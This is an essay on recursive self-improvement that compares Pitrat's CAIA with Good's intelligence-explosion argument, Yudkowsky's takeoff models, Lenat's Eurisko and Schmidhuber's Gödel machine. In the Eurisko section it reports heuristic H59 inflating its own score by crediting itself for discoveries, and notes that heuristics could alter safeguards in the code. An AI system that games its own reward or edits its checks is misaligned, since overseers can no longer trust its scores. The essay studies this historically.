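# Jacques Pitrat and recursive self-improvement, compared with Good, Lenat, Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky

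## What is recursive self-improvement, and why did Good, Pitrat and Yudkowsky expect it to speed up?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", listed self-improvement among seven problems to study (Hall, *Self-improving AI*, 2007). Ten years later, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that the process would keep accelerating once machines surpassed people, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Jacques Pitrat in France and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the United States reached similar conclusions in different ways. Of the three, only Pitrat spent his career writing programs to put the idea into practice.

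Prade and Haton (2022), in *L’œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, describe Pitrat (1934–2019) as the first French researcher in artificial intelligence. He trained as a weapons engineer, defended a thesis on a theorem-proving program in 1966, and joined the CNRS, the French national research organisation, in 1967. He retired in 2000 but kept working until the last months of his life. His former student Cazenave (2020), in *Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, writes that he directed seventy doctoral theses and was a fellow of the AAAI, the American-based association for AI research. Pitrat's later work centred on three programs. MACISTE was a general problem solver. MALICE solves constraint problems, which involve finding values that satisfy a given set of conditions. CAIA (*Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle*) was developed around MALICE, and Pitrat hoped it would become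 an artificial AI researcher.

### Performance, metaknowledge and bootstrapping

"Self-improvement" can mean improvement in performance, where a system does its tasks better or faster, or improvement in the ability to improve, where it gets better at finding or making further improvements to itself. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that started in 2017 from the bare rules of Go and became the best player in the world by playing against itself. Its learning procedure stayed as the programmers had written it, so only its performance improved. The two kinds of improvement overlap when a system's task is to improve programs, which makes claims about self-improvement easy to misread.

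Pitrat's approach relied on metaknowledge, which is knowledge about knowledge. His programs stored their knowledge largely as if–then rules. Each rule has properties, such as how many conditions and conclusions it contains, so a program can also hold rules about its rules. Porcheron gives the example that if rule R1 has fewer conditions than rule R2, then R1 is easier to evaluate. If the program also stores the number of conditions in each rule as facts, it can use its ordinary reasoning to work out which rules are easier to evaluate, and no programmer has to fix the order in which to try them in advance.

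Bootstrapping means using each version of a system to help build the next. Programmers have long done this with compilers, which translate a programming language into machine instructions. A compiler written in the language it translates has to be built in stages, because at first nothing exists to translate it. The programmer first writes, in machine instructions, a compiler for a small part of the language. She then uses that part to write a compiler for a larger part, translates it with the first compiler, and repeats the process until the whole language is covered. Pitrat thought the method was useful whenever people think a job would be easier if they had already done it.

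In a thesis he finished under Pitrat in 1990, Porcheron tried the method on rules. He wrote about 500 metarules, most of which analyse a set of rules and turn it into efficient code. They did well on the rules of a prototype industrial expert system. Pitrat told him that this was very good, but that he must now apply the metarules to themselves. Porcheron did so with about forty of them. The compiled metarules ran much faster than on a conventional inference engine (the program that applies rules to facts), and slightly faster than a starting version that followed a hand-written order of execution.

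Porcheron concludes that the system had improved itself, which is true of its speed. Since its job was compiling rules, it could also compile the next set of rules faster. But the metarules contained no more knowledge of how to compile well than before, so using them to compile themselves a second time should produce the same code and no further gain in speed.

### Three arguments for acceleration

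In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it stayed docile.

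Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The two premises imply that the machine designs machines better than people do, but not that it can design something better than itself, or that the steps stay large. Hall gives a similar example in which people can build an AI equal to a person. That AI can build another equal to itself, and this can continue forever without any increase in intelligence. Good's machine starts above human level, but his argument needs the same missing premise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) credits this premise to the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls it the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

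Pitrat began with knowledge, and with programs far below the human level. Some metaknowledge, like the rule about counting conditions, helps a program use what it knows, and some helps it find new knowledge. In his lectures Pitrat borrowed an example from AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs by the American researcher Douglas Lenat. If a concept involves a set, the program should study the cases where that set is very small or very large. When this rule is applied to the divisors of whole numbers, the numbers with very few divisors turn out to be the primes.

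A rule for finding knowledge is itself knowledge, in the same form as the rest, so a program can apply such rules to themselves to look for better ones. In a 1995 article in the journal *Quaderni*, which Porcheron quotes at length, Pitrat argued that progress would be slow at first, but that each advance would speed up later ones, and AI would eventually do most of the work of bringing itself to its final state. The first half of this reasoning is sound, because if rules of discovery can apply to themselves, a program can use them to improve its own ability to make discoveries. Whether each improvement takes less time than the last depends on how many better rules there are and how hard they are to find. In the quoted passages, Pitrat hopes for this speed-up but doesn't estimate either quantity.

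Pitrat also relied on a premise absent from Good's argument. He doubted "that human intelligence could ever realize alone such a difficult task" as building AI more intelligent than people (quoted from his web page by Prade and Haton). Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, gives the reasons. People cannot add a module to their own brains or alter one, and they hold only a handful of items in short-term memory. They also have no access to their unconscious processes and cannot explain where their intuitions come from. Because of this last limit, Pitrat had already concluded in 1979 that programs would have to discover much of their knowledge for themselves. Experts cannot simply list what they know, because particular problems bring it to mind.

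Good's argument starts from the first ultraintelligent machine, but Pitrat thought people could not build that machine without help from AI. If he was right, AI must start helping while it is still weak. The limits that Sabah lists are real, but they show only that the work is hard for individuals. They do not rule out that many people could do it over generations with ordinary software tools.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described his starting point in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) as a seed AI, a self-improving AI that enhances itself until it can decide what to do next. By 2013 he had turned the forecast into a question about returns. An AI does cognitive work, invests some of it in better algorithms or more hardware for itself, and then uses these improvements in its later work. The outcome depends on how much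 further improvement each improvement makes possible.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons, and a reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, with the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how soon each gain feeds back as well as on its size. An AI that rewrites its own code can use the result almost at once, whereas one that needs a new chip factory must wait years.

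### Twelve months for the first redesign

A small calculation shows what the three arguments leave open. Suppose that a system needs 12 months for its first redesign and that each redesign makes the next one 1.5 times faster. The second takes 8 months and the third a little over 5. Each time is two-thirds of the one before, so even an endless series has a finite sum:

12 + 12 × (2/3) + 12 × (2/3)² + … = 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months.

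If each redesign is also 1.5 times harder than the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every redesign takes 12 months. The system finishes three in 36 months. If speed grows by a factor s at each step and difficulty by a factor d, the nth redesign takes 12 × (d/s)ⁿ⁻¹ months, and the total time for an endless series of redesigns is finite only if d is smaller than s.

| Assumption | First four redesigns, in months | Time for the endless series |
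|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times faster each time, difficulty constant | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 36 months |
| 1.5 times faster, 1.5 times harder | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no limit |
| 1.5 times faster, 1.8 times harder | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | no limit |
| Speed gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, difficulty constant | 12, 8, 6.4, 5.7 | no limit |

In the second row, the system keeps getting better at improving itself, but the redesigns don't speed up. In the last row, they speed up for a while, but the time for each one levels off at about five months. A few early successes would look much the same in the first and last rows.

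Yudkowsky does a similar calculation with computer chips. He supposes that human engineers double chip speed every 18 months. If the engineers then ran on the chips they design, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the series would again add up to 36 months. Physical limits would interrupt any such curve, so he concludes only that research should go substantially faster once researchers can apply its results to their own thinking.

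### The objection from diminishing returns

The lower rows of the table show the standard objection in numbers. Most search problems grow exponentially and the easy discoveries are made first, so a constant gain in results may take more and more work. Yudkowsky himself calls this case the "intelligence fizzle". An AI that invests work w gets back only about log(w), and reinvesting that adds very little.

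The record of early AI supported the objection. Hall reports that many researchers spoke of the "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself without bound. Over several decades, learning programs, including Eurisko, had improved for a while and then stalled. Hall agrees that this was true of the programs people had built, but asks whether it must be true of every possible program. He gives two reasons to think it might be. A chimpanzee learns but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Any usable learner also needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower. As evidence against a general limit, he cites evolution, which faced an ever larger space of possible organisms and did not stop at single cells.

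Hall argues from the example of the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions and die, but science as a whole replaces its assumptions and shows no upper bound on what it can learn. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it would require a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist. Any takeoff would then come more slowly than we would expect if we imagined a single machine rewriting itself.

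Science is awkward evidence, though, because its steady progress has taken a rapidly growing number of researchers. Yudkowsky suspects that in many fields exponentially greater investment now produces roughly the same amount of progress each year. He blames social factors that dilute the average contribution, but also mentions a less cynical explanation, that later science is harder, which is the second row of the table.

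In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil raised the second row's scenario with Yudkowsky in person, suggesting off the cuff that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that this would require a coincidence. Human engineers kept doubling chip speeds for decades without any change in their brains. If difficulty rose steeply enough to cancel the gains from much better designers, it should have slowed those engineers badly, unless it happened to steepen just as machines took over the work. One objection is that the engineering effort was not constant, because Intel spent exponentially more money and working hours on each generation of chips. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that computing power grew faster than the spending.

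Yudkowsky also draws evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were far harder than the last. Brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky argues that if better brain "algorithms" had brought sharply diminishing returns, evolution would have shrunk the brain to save energy. This is good evidence against the idea that progress stalls somewhere below the human level. It is weaker evidence about self-improving software, because natural selection improved brains, which did not redesign themselves. Yudkowsky also allows that the difficulty curves for evolution and for AI engineering almost certainly differ.

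The economist Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky on this kind of inference. They debated in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, and a book later collected both exchanges as the AI-Foom debate ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Hanson also expected growth to speed up. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps in the long-run growth rate, at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and expected another, after which output might double within weeks. But he expected it to come from a whole economy of machine workers trading with one another. He distrusted Yudkowsky's curves of difficulty and cognitive return because nobody had tested them on familiar cases.

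Yudkowsky answered that past growth rates all came from human brains of fixed design and might not continue if the designers changed. He added that people who forecast from historical precedent choose different precedents and get different answers. Both criticisms are valid, because Hanson's trend leaves out the change in dispute and Yudkowsky's model has no measured values for the quantities that would settle it. They still disagree about whether one system could get ahead of everyone else by improving itself.

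Yudkowsky is closer to Pitrat than to Good on where such a process could begin. He thinks it could start with far less than ultraintelligence. He also accepts that running an optimising compiler on itself again and again, which is close to what Porcheron's metarules did once, doesn't produce an explosion. Below some threshold of ability the AI contributes little, just as mice, he remarks, would have a hard time modifying mice. Human scientists must keep supplying the improvements until the AI can do computer science about as well as they can. Pitrat worked below that threshold and, according to Porcheron, always insisted that it is extremely difficult to find the minimal set of metaknowledge from which a program could start to build itself.

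## How did Pitrat bootstrap CAIA, and what did it show?

Pitrat had not found the minimal set of metaknowledge either, so he started with a program that did a small part of the job and used each version to build the next. By 2009 CAIA had gone through about 1,500 versions. It generated all of its own C code and could run unattended for more than a month. But Pitrat chose the changes for each new version, and no known series of tests shows that CAIA became better at improving itself.

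### Rules in any order

A rule language can be built in stages, as a compiler can. The programmer first writes a simple engine that runs rules in the order listed, and a starting language that allows only some kinds of condition. She uses these to write metarules that compile a fuller language, in which the order of the rules no longer matters because the metarules determine it. In Porcheron's thesis, 100 of the 500 metarules generated the starting language, and the other 400 analysed and compiled the fuller one.

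To choose an order, the metarules first work out which rules can affect which. In one of Porcheron's example rules, z is a friend of x if y is a friend of x, z is a friend of y, and z is over 20. Under one of his metarules, rule R1 influences rule R2 if R1 adds a kind of fact that appears in R2's conditions. The friendship rule therefore influences itself, so an engine might keep running it in a loop. The metarules build a graph of these influences, split it into groups of connected rules and put the groups in order. They also decide which intermediate results the compiled program should keep in memory.

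In the slides for a 2020 tribute to Pitrat, Porcheron describes the main result as getting rid of the starting language without losing speed. The small gain in speed that Porcheron got by applying metarules to themselves was a bonus. Without the starting language, the next change is easier, because a programmer can add a rule without working out where it belongs. This is a modest gain in the ability of the programmer and the program together, rather than the program alone, to make improvements.

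### From MACISTE to CAIA

Pitrat had been working along these lines since 1982 with MACISTE. He aimed to replace instructions with statements that a program can use in several ways. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2021), in *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat*, quote his example A = ADD(B, C). An ordinary instruction would only calculate A from B and C, but a program can also use this statement to calculate B or C from the other two values, or to detect a contradiction when all three are known and do not fit.

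In *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, Quinqueton (2022) recalls a 1986 lecture in which Pitrat explained how he was turning the instructions of MACISTE's inference engine into rules. Pitrat suggested measuring progress by the time it takes to halve the number of instructions left in the program, like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. This would be easy to measure, but it only tracks how much of the system consists of rules that the system can examine. A system with no instructions left could still be bad at finding better rules.

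CAIA grew out of MACISTE. Its solver, MALICE, follows the design of ALICE, a general constraint solver developed by Pitrat's student Jean-Louis Laurière. According to Quinqueton, MALICE can work in three ways. It can reason until very few cases are left to try, much as a person would. It can write a program that searches through the possibilities, then compile and run it. Or it can reason as far as possible and write such a program only for what remains.

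Pitrat's *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (2008) describes five agents, of which MALICE, MONITOR and MANAGER are the most important. MONITOR supervises MALICE. MANAGER chooses what to do next, writes the search programs, generates knowledge for MALICE to use, makes up new problems, runs experiments and gathers the information needed to find bugs. The name "artificial scientist" comes mostly from MANAGER's work. Prade and Haton caution that CAIA is closer to a super version of ALICE than to a human brain.

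CAIA searches among methods as well as among values. Sabah explains that each method comes with triggers that suggest it, conditions that rule it out and a priority. He gives the example of finding all positive whole numbers m and n, below 10¹⁸, such that

4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034.

Trying every value of n would take 10¹⁸ steps, or 10⁹ after noticing that n² must also stay below about 10¹⁸. CAIA needs only a short argument. The right side is even and so is 4m, so 3n² must be even, which makes n even and n² a multiple of 4. The left side is then a multiple of 4, but the right side, which ends in 34, is not, so there is no solution. This argument covers all whole numbers, including negative ones, which trying cases one by one could not do.

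In *Artificial Beings*, Pitrat (2009) calls an unattended run of CAIA a "life". Several lasted more than 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, on an ordinary PC with a 1.8 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. Bugs occurred, but none stopped a run, because CAIA could break out of a loop and find the faulty instructions. Pitrat usually ended a life after about a month, when he had more than enough ideas for improvements.

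The 2008 report compares the results of one life with those of human AI researchers. This comparison can show how well one version performs, but not whether it is better at improving itself than the previous version.

### The Saint-Exupéry problem

Quinqueton takes a longer example from Pitrat's blog. A rectangular box consists of one-centimetre cubes, and its height equals the diagonal of its base. The area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime number. How tall is the box? If A and B are the sides of the base, C is the height and P is the prime, then

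A × B = 311,850 × P

A² + B² = C².

CAIA first looks for symmetries, which are ways of swapping the unknowns that leave the conditions unchanged. It treats this search as another constraint problem and solves it with the same method as the others. The only symmetry is swapping A and B, so CAIA adds the condition B ≤ A to avoid finding every solution twice.

CAIA then makes many deductions and afterwards picks out the ones the solution needs, which form its explanation. The first of these, deduction 22 in CAIA's numbering, leaves three cases: A, B and C are all even, only A and C are odd, or only B and C are odd.

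If all three are even, A × B is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is even but not a multiple of 4, P must be even, and the only even prime is 2. In the other two cases, CAIA uses the fact that the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. If B and C are odd, then A² = C² − B² is a multiple of 8, so A is a multiple of 4. Likewise, if A and C are odd, B is a multiple of 4. In both cases A × B is again a multiple of 4, so P = 2.

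This gives A × B = 623,700. CAIA tries every pair of factors with the right combination of odd and even: 30 pairs when both are even, 36 when only A is even and 24 when only B is even. A² + B² is a perfect square for two of the 90:

- A = 825, B = 756, C = 1,119
- A = 1,155, B = 540, C = 1,275

The box is therefore 1,119 or 1,275 centimetres tall.

The mathematicians' proof is shorter and doesn't require trying cases, but it introduces three extra unknowns. Pitrat thought CAIA's version was clearer, though its 30 trials with both sides even were unnecessary. Halving both sides leaves two odd numbers. The square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, so the two squares add up to a number with remainder 2, which no perfect square has. CAIA used the same fact about odd squares in the other two cases.

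The search for symmetries matters most for self-improvement. CAIA uses its ordinary solver to search for them, so a better solver finds symmetries more easily, and these make other problems easier to solve. This is a feedback loop, but a short one. In this problem, the symmetry halves the number of pairs to try, from 180 to 90, and once CAIA has removed it, there is nothing more to gain.

### Half a million lines of generated code

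In February 2016 Pitrat gave a copy of CAIA's code to his friend Basile Starynkevitch, a software engineer. The copy contained 3,834 C files totalling 514,950 lines, according to Starynkevitch and Chakravarti, and CAIA could regenerate all of them in about half an hour. Sabah puts the total at 450,000 lines and writes that Pitrat had written none of them.

CAIA managed this because it stored its knowledge as rules, including the rules for translating rules into C. If Pitrat improved a translation rule, the next regeneration applied the improvement to every file, including the translator's own, so one change could make the whole system faster within the hour. Regenerating the code again without changing any rules would bring no further gain, as with Porcheron's metarules.

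Pitrat acknowledged in his book that CAIA also relied on two large programs it had not written, the GCC compiler and the Linux operating system. He told Starynkevitch that CAIA used only a small part of the C language and so did not depend that much on GCC. But Starynkevitch (2020), in *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, found that compiling CAIA used about 80% of GCC's optimisation passes, the steps that make the machine code faster. He estimated that CAIA would lose perhaps 30% of its performance without them. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti later estimated the slowdown at between 30% and a factor of three. A good part of CAIA's speed therefore came from GCC, which CAIA could not improve and which has about 5.6 million lines of code, more than ten times as many as CAIA.

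An undated blog post by the software company Yseop, about a seminar Pitrat gave in Paris, gives a different figure, saying that CAIA had programmed about 15% of its own modules. The two figures probably measure different things. CAIA produced all of the C code, but from rules Pitrat had mostly written himself. If so, the 15% is the better guide to how much of its own design CAIA had taken over.

### Who improved CAIA?

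In *Artificial Beings*, Pitrat calls himself the "leader" of the bootstrap, who analyses the results, decides when to make a new version and makes the changes that define it. The table shows how he and CAIA divided the work at that time.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Make up problems, solve them and try other methods | CAIA |
| Analyse the experiments | CAIA |
| Interpret the analyses | Pitrat |
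| Find the faulty instructions behind a bug | CAIA |
| Correct them | Pitrat |
| Choose the changes for the next version | Pitrat |
| Translate the rules into C | CAIA |

CAIA did a lot of the bootstrapping work, and it created its own methods for solving particular problems. It also judged its results, an ability that Pitrat linked to conscience. For example, it decided whether a new problem was worth keeping. But Pitrat made the decisions that turned one version into the next.

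The Yseop post gives the same account. Whenever Pitrat took on a new problem, he tried to add rules, especially metarules, that would solve it without spoiling CAIA's ability to solve the earlier ones. By the time of the seminar, CAIA could handle 230 families of problems. Checking that it could still solve earlier problems was a sensible test for a change, but the test would only reject harmful changes, not identify those that made later improvements easier to find.

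According to the post, CAIA also used new metarules to rewrite some of its existing modules, which persuaded Pitrat that AI is better than people at programming AI. This account is the best evidence that CAIA improved parts of itself, but it doesn't show whether the rewritten modules helped CAIA rewrite others.

*Artificial Beings* contains a good criterion for settling the matter. Pitrat writes that if each version is better than the last, either the steps get bigger or the human help can decrease. He could have tested the first by running, say, versions 500, 1,000 and 1,500 on the same problems, and the second by recording how many hours he spent on each version. He would have had to run the versions on the same computer, because CAIA and its predecessors moved from a Sun workstation to a PC and then to a Mac, and newer machines would have made even an unchanged program faster.

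Colleagues who wrote about CAIA after Pitrat's death describe its size, its methods and particular solutions, but no tests of this kind. The count of 1,500 versions cannot replace such tests. It averages a little over one version a week from 1985 to 2009, but does not show how large a step each version was.

Pitrat did report a decrease in human help. He wrote that CAIA could do more and more tasks at least as well as he could, and that he handed these over to spend his time on the rest. His account deserves some weight because he knew the system better than anyone, but it is one man's judgement of his own program, and he added that AI was still very far from progressing without people. Dormoy (2022), in *La collaboration d'EDF avec l'équipe Pitrat, des années 1980 à 2000*, recalls that in his yearly talks to his team about the bootstrap, Pitrat reported progress but did not hide his doubts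 or even his complaints about the extreme difficulty of the task.

Outsiders can check little of this. Pitrat was CAIA's only regular user. He did not share the code with students or colleagues while he was developing it, which Starynkevitch and Chakravarti attribute to modesty. He also did not want to spend time on documentation. CAIA stored its rules in 5,976 binary data files, with no text version, and Pitrat described the file format only in handwritten notebooks. The C code has short, uninformative names and no explanatory comments.

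Starynkevitch compiled the 2016 copy and listed some of its rules, after writing a small program to repair one of the generated files. But he tried for several hours to adapt a compilation rule from macOS to Linux and failed. The command that starts a life has a warning next to it that nobody must use it, because Pitrat had made many changes and had not finished them. So the surviving copy supports the claim that CAIA generated its own code, but it is a poor basis for repeating one of the month-long runs, and nobody appears to have repeated one.

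### RefPerSys and The AI Scientist

Starynkevitch set out to build a successor to CAIA, RefPerSys (Reflexive Persistent System), that other people could use. It keeps Pitrat's plan of a program that generates its own code and reasons with metarules, but reverses many of his practical choices. It saves its data as text, relies on existing software libraries and uses version control, so the programmers can restore an earlier state if a bug prevents the system from regenerating itself. In 2021 it had no funding or applications, and its developers worked on it in their spare time. They had written more than 22,000 lines of C++ by hand and still needed to build the generator that would replace that code, so RefPerSys was then further from writing itself than CAIA had been.

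Researchers have since tried to build an artificial AI researcher using language models. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper. Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage but did not change them. Lu and colleagues argue that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but at a higher total cost because it would have had to complete the others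 as well.

Their study includes the kind of measurement that is missing for CAIA. They built an automated reviewer whose accept-or-reject decisions were about as accurate as those of human reviewers, and used it to score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with language models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores rose clearly with the model's release date. But other developers had built those models, so The AI Scientist improved because people gave it a better model. Recursive self-improvement would require the system's own research to produce a better model, which would then have to do better research.

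## How do Eurisko and the Gödel machine differ from CAIA?

Eurisko and the Gödel machine differ from CAIA mainly in who or what judges a change. Pitrat judged each new version of CAIA himself. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed between 1976 and 1984, scored its own heuristics, and Lenat reviewed them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proof with tests on programming problems.

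| System | What it may change in itself | What decides that a change is good | What people supply | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIA | All its C code, which it regenerates from rules | Pitrat | Most of the rules and the changes for each version | Pitrat's death in 2019 |
| Eurisko | Its heuristics, its concepts and the format that holds them | Scores, and Lenat's reviews | Starting concepts and heuristics for each subject | Too little knowledge to keep learning, in Lenat's view |
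| Gödel machine | Any of its software | A proof | Axioms, a measure of reward and a first program | No known machine has found a useful rewrite |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a language model, but not the model | Scores on programming tests | The model, the tests and the selection rule | 50% on its main test after 80 rounds |

### One heuristic rewrites another

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s to discover mathematical concepts. In the example Pitrat borrowed for his lectures, the heuristic of studying extreme cases leads from sets of divisors to the primes. The opposite extreme, numbers with very many divisors, led AM to the numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, although Porcheron recalls that this extreme seems to lead nowhere. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these numbers in 1915.

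AM could find concepts but not heuristics, and its original heuristics gave less guidance as its concepts moved away from simple sets. Lenat therefore designed Eurisko to search for heuristics too. It stores each heuristic as a "unit", a record whose slots hold its conditions, its actions, its creator and a Worth score from 0 to 1,000. Concepts have the same format, so a heuristic that can modify a concept can also modify a heuristic. Pitrat's metarules use the same idea.

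*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, describes a change to a heuristic called H12. Because H12 had often succeeded, another heuristic recommended making it more general. H12's quick test for relevance joined its conditions with AND, and a third heuristic replaced AND with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko applied the new heuristics only some of the time while it recorded their results, and eventually kept two.

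This slightly improves the system's ability to improve itself, because the two survivors will block a kind of bad change. With CAIA, Pitrat made such corrections himself.

Eurisko did less well when it changed its own program code. It ran in Lisp, which has a fast test called EQ for whether two items are the same object in memory, and a slower one called EQUAL for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few of these changes made the program faster, but most caused bugs, because two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. Lenat had also let Eurisko modify the loop that chose its next task, and reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". CAIA's regeneration was far more reliable, but it changed only what Pitrat had changed in the rules.

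### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. The rules filled over a hundred pages, and each ship had about 50 adjustable parameters. Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a fleet of about 20 large ships, close to what most human players chose. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules, which it used to make further changes.

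By the 1981 tournament Eurisko had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire the fleet lost about 15 ships and sank 5 of the enemy's 20, and at that rate the enemy would run out of ships first. The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat, the last survivor of a beaten fleet, escaped damage round after round. The fleet won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour.

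Many of the winning ideas exploited quirks in the rules. For example, one hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledges that such discoveries have little bearing on real naval warfare.

After about every 12 hours of computing, Lenat deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on the game, which implies around a hundred reviews. Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He did not report a run without the reviews, which could have tested this estimate. But he also reported that Eurisko produced all the unusual designs itself, which is more than anyone has documented for CAIA's part in its own redesign.

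Eurisko's second win is more interesting for self-improvement, because something it had learned about searching helped it search again. In 1981 it had formed a general heuristic that the best choice in fleet design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The new rules made many of its old designs useless, but this heuristic still applied and quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that played a key part in the 1982 fleet. How much the heuristic helped is unknown, because Lenat did not run a copy without the 1981 heuristics for comparison.

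Lenat discovered a weakness in the scores when a new heuristic, H59, reached a Worth of 999. He could not at first see why it scored so highly, but then found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could modify Eurisko's code, they could also modify any safeguard written in that code, so Lenat finally made a small part of the program that they could not change. Pitrat's decisions about CAIA's next version were already outside the program, so no rule could alter them, but CAIA could therefore improve no faster than Pitrat worked.

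### Why did Eurisko run dry?

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown trace much of the difficulty to how the programs represented their knowledge. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a definition of a list of lists. Small changes like this often produced sensible concepts because Lisp is closely related to mathematics.

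Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp. Lenat originally stored each one as two blocks of code, IF and THEN, some longer than a page. Small changes to a page of code usually break it. Over six years he split the blocks into many slots with narrow purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko could also add slots itself, and it created about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

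The yield was still low in mathematics, where Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. None of these heuristics was both powerful and specific to the mathematics Eurisko was studying. Lenat suspected that people had already explored the subject too thoroughly, but said the problem might also be the way he had represented it.

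Lenat soon put more weight on a different cause. In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued that learning programs had trouble scaling up because they knew too little about the world. People learn something new by comparing it with things they already know, so a program that knows little has little to compare new things with. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat estimated that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old child about a billion.

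His remedy was Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to enter by hand what everybody knows, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. By 1989 it had about half a million entries. Lenat expected a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when it would take less work to have Cyc learn mostly by itself from texts than to keep entering knowledge by hand. This did not happen on schedule, and people went on entering knowledge by hand for decades.

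Lenat and Pitrat thus drew opposite lessons from the same difficulty. Pitrat thought programs must discover knowledge because people cannot list what they know, while Lenat concluded that programs cannot discover much until people have listed a great deal. Cyc's missed deadline supports Pitrat's doubts about listing. CAIA does not show that his alternative works, though, because he wrote most of its rules by hand.

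In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but that each improvement led to too few others. He argued that it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. This explanation fits the record, but so do a poor representation and a lack of knowledge, and the three overlap.

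Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because no one had studied why it succeeded and then stalled. Such a study may now be possible, because the programmer white-flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* finding what looks like a complete copy of the code.

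### A proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine removes the need for scores that a heuristic could inflate. It has one program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. People supply axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, its environment and its reward. The search looks for a replacement program together with a proof of the following statement, in which t₁ is the time of the switch:

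u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

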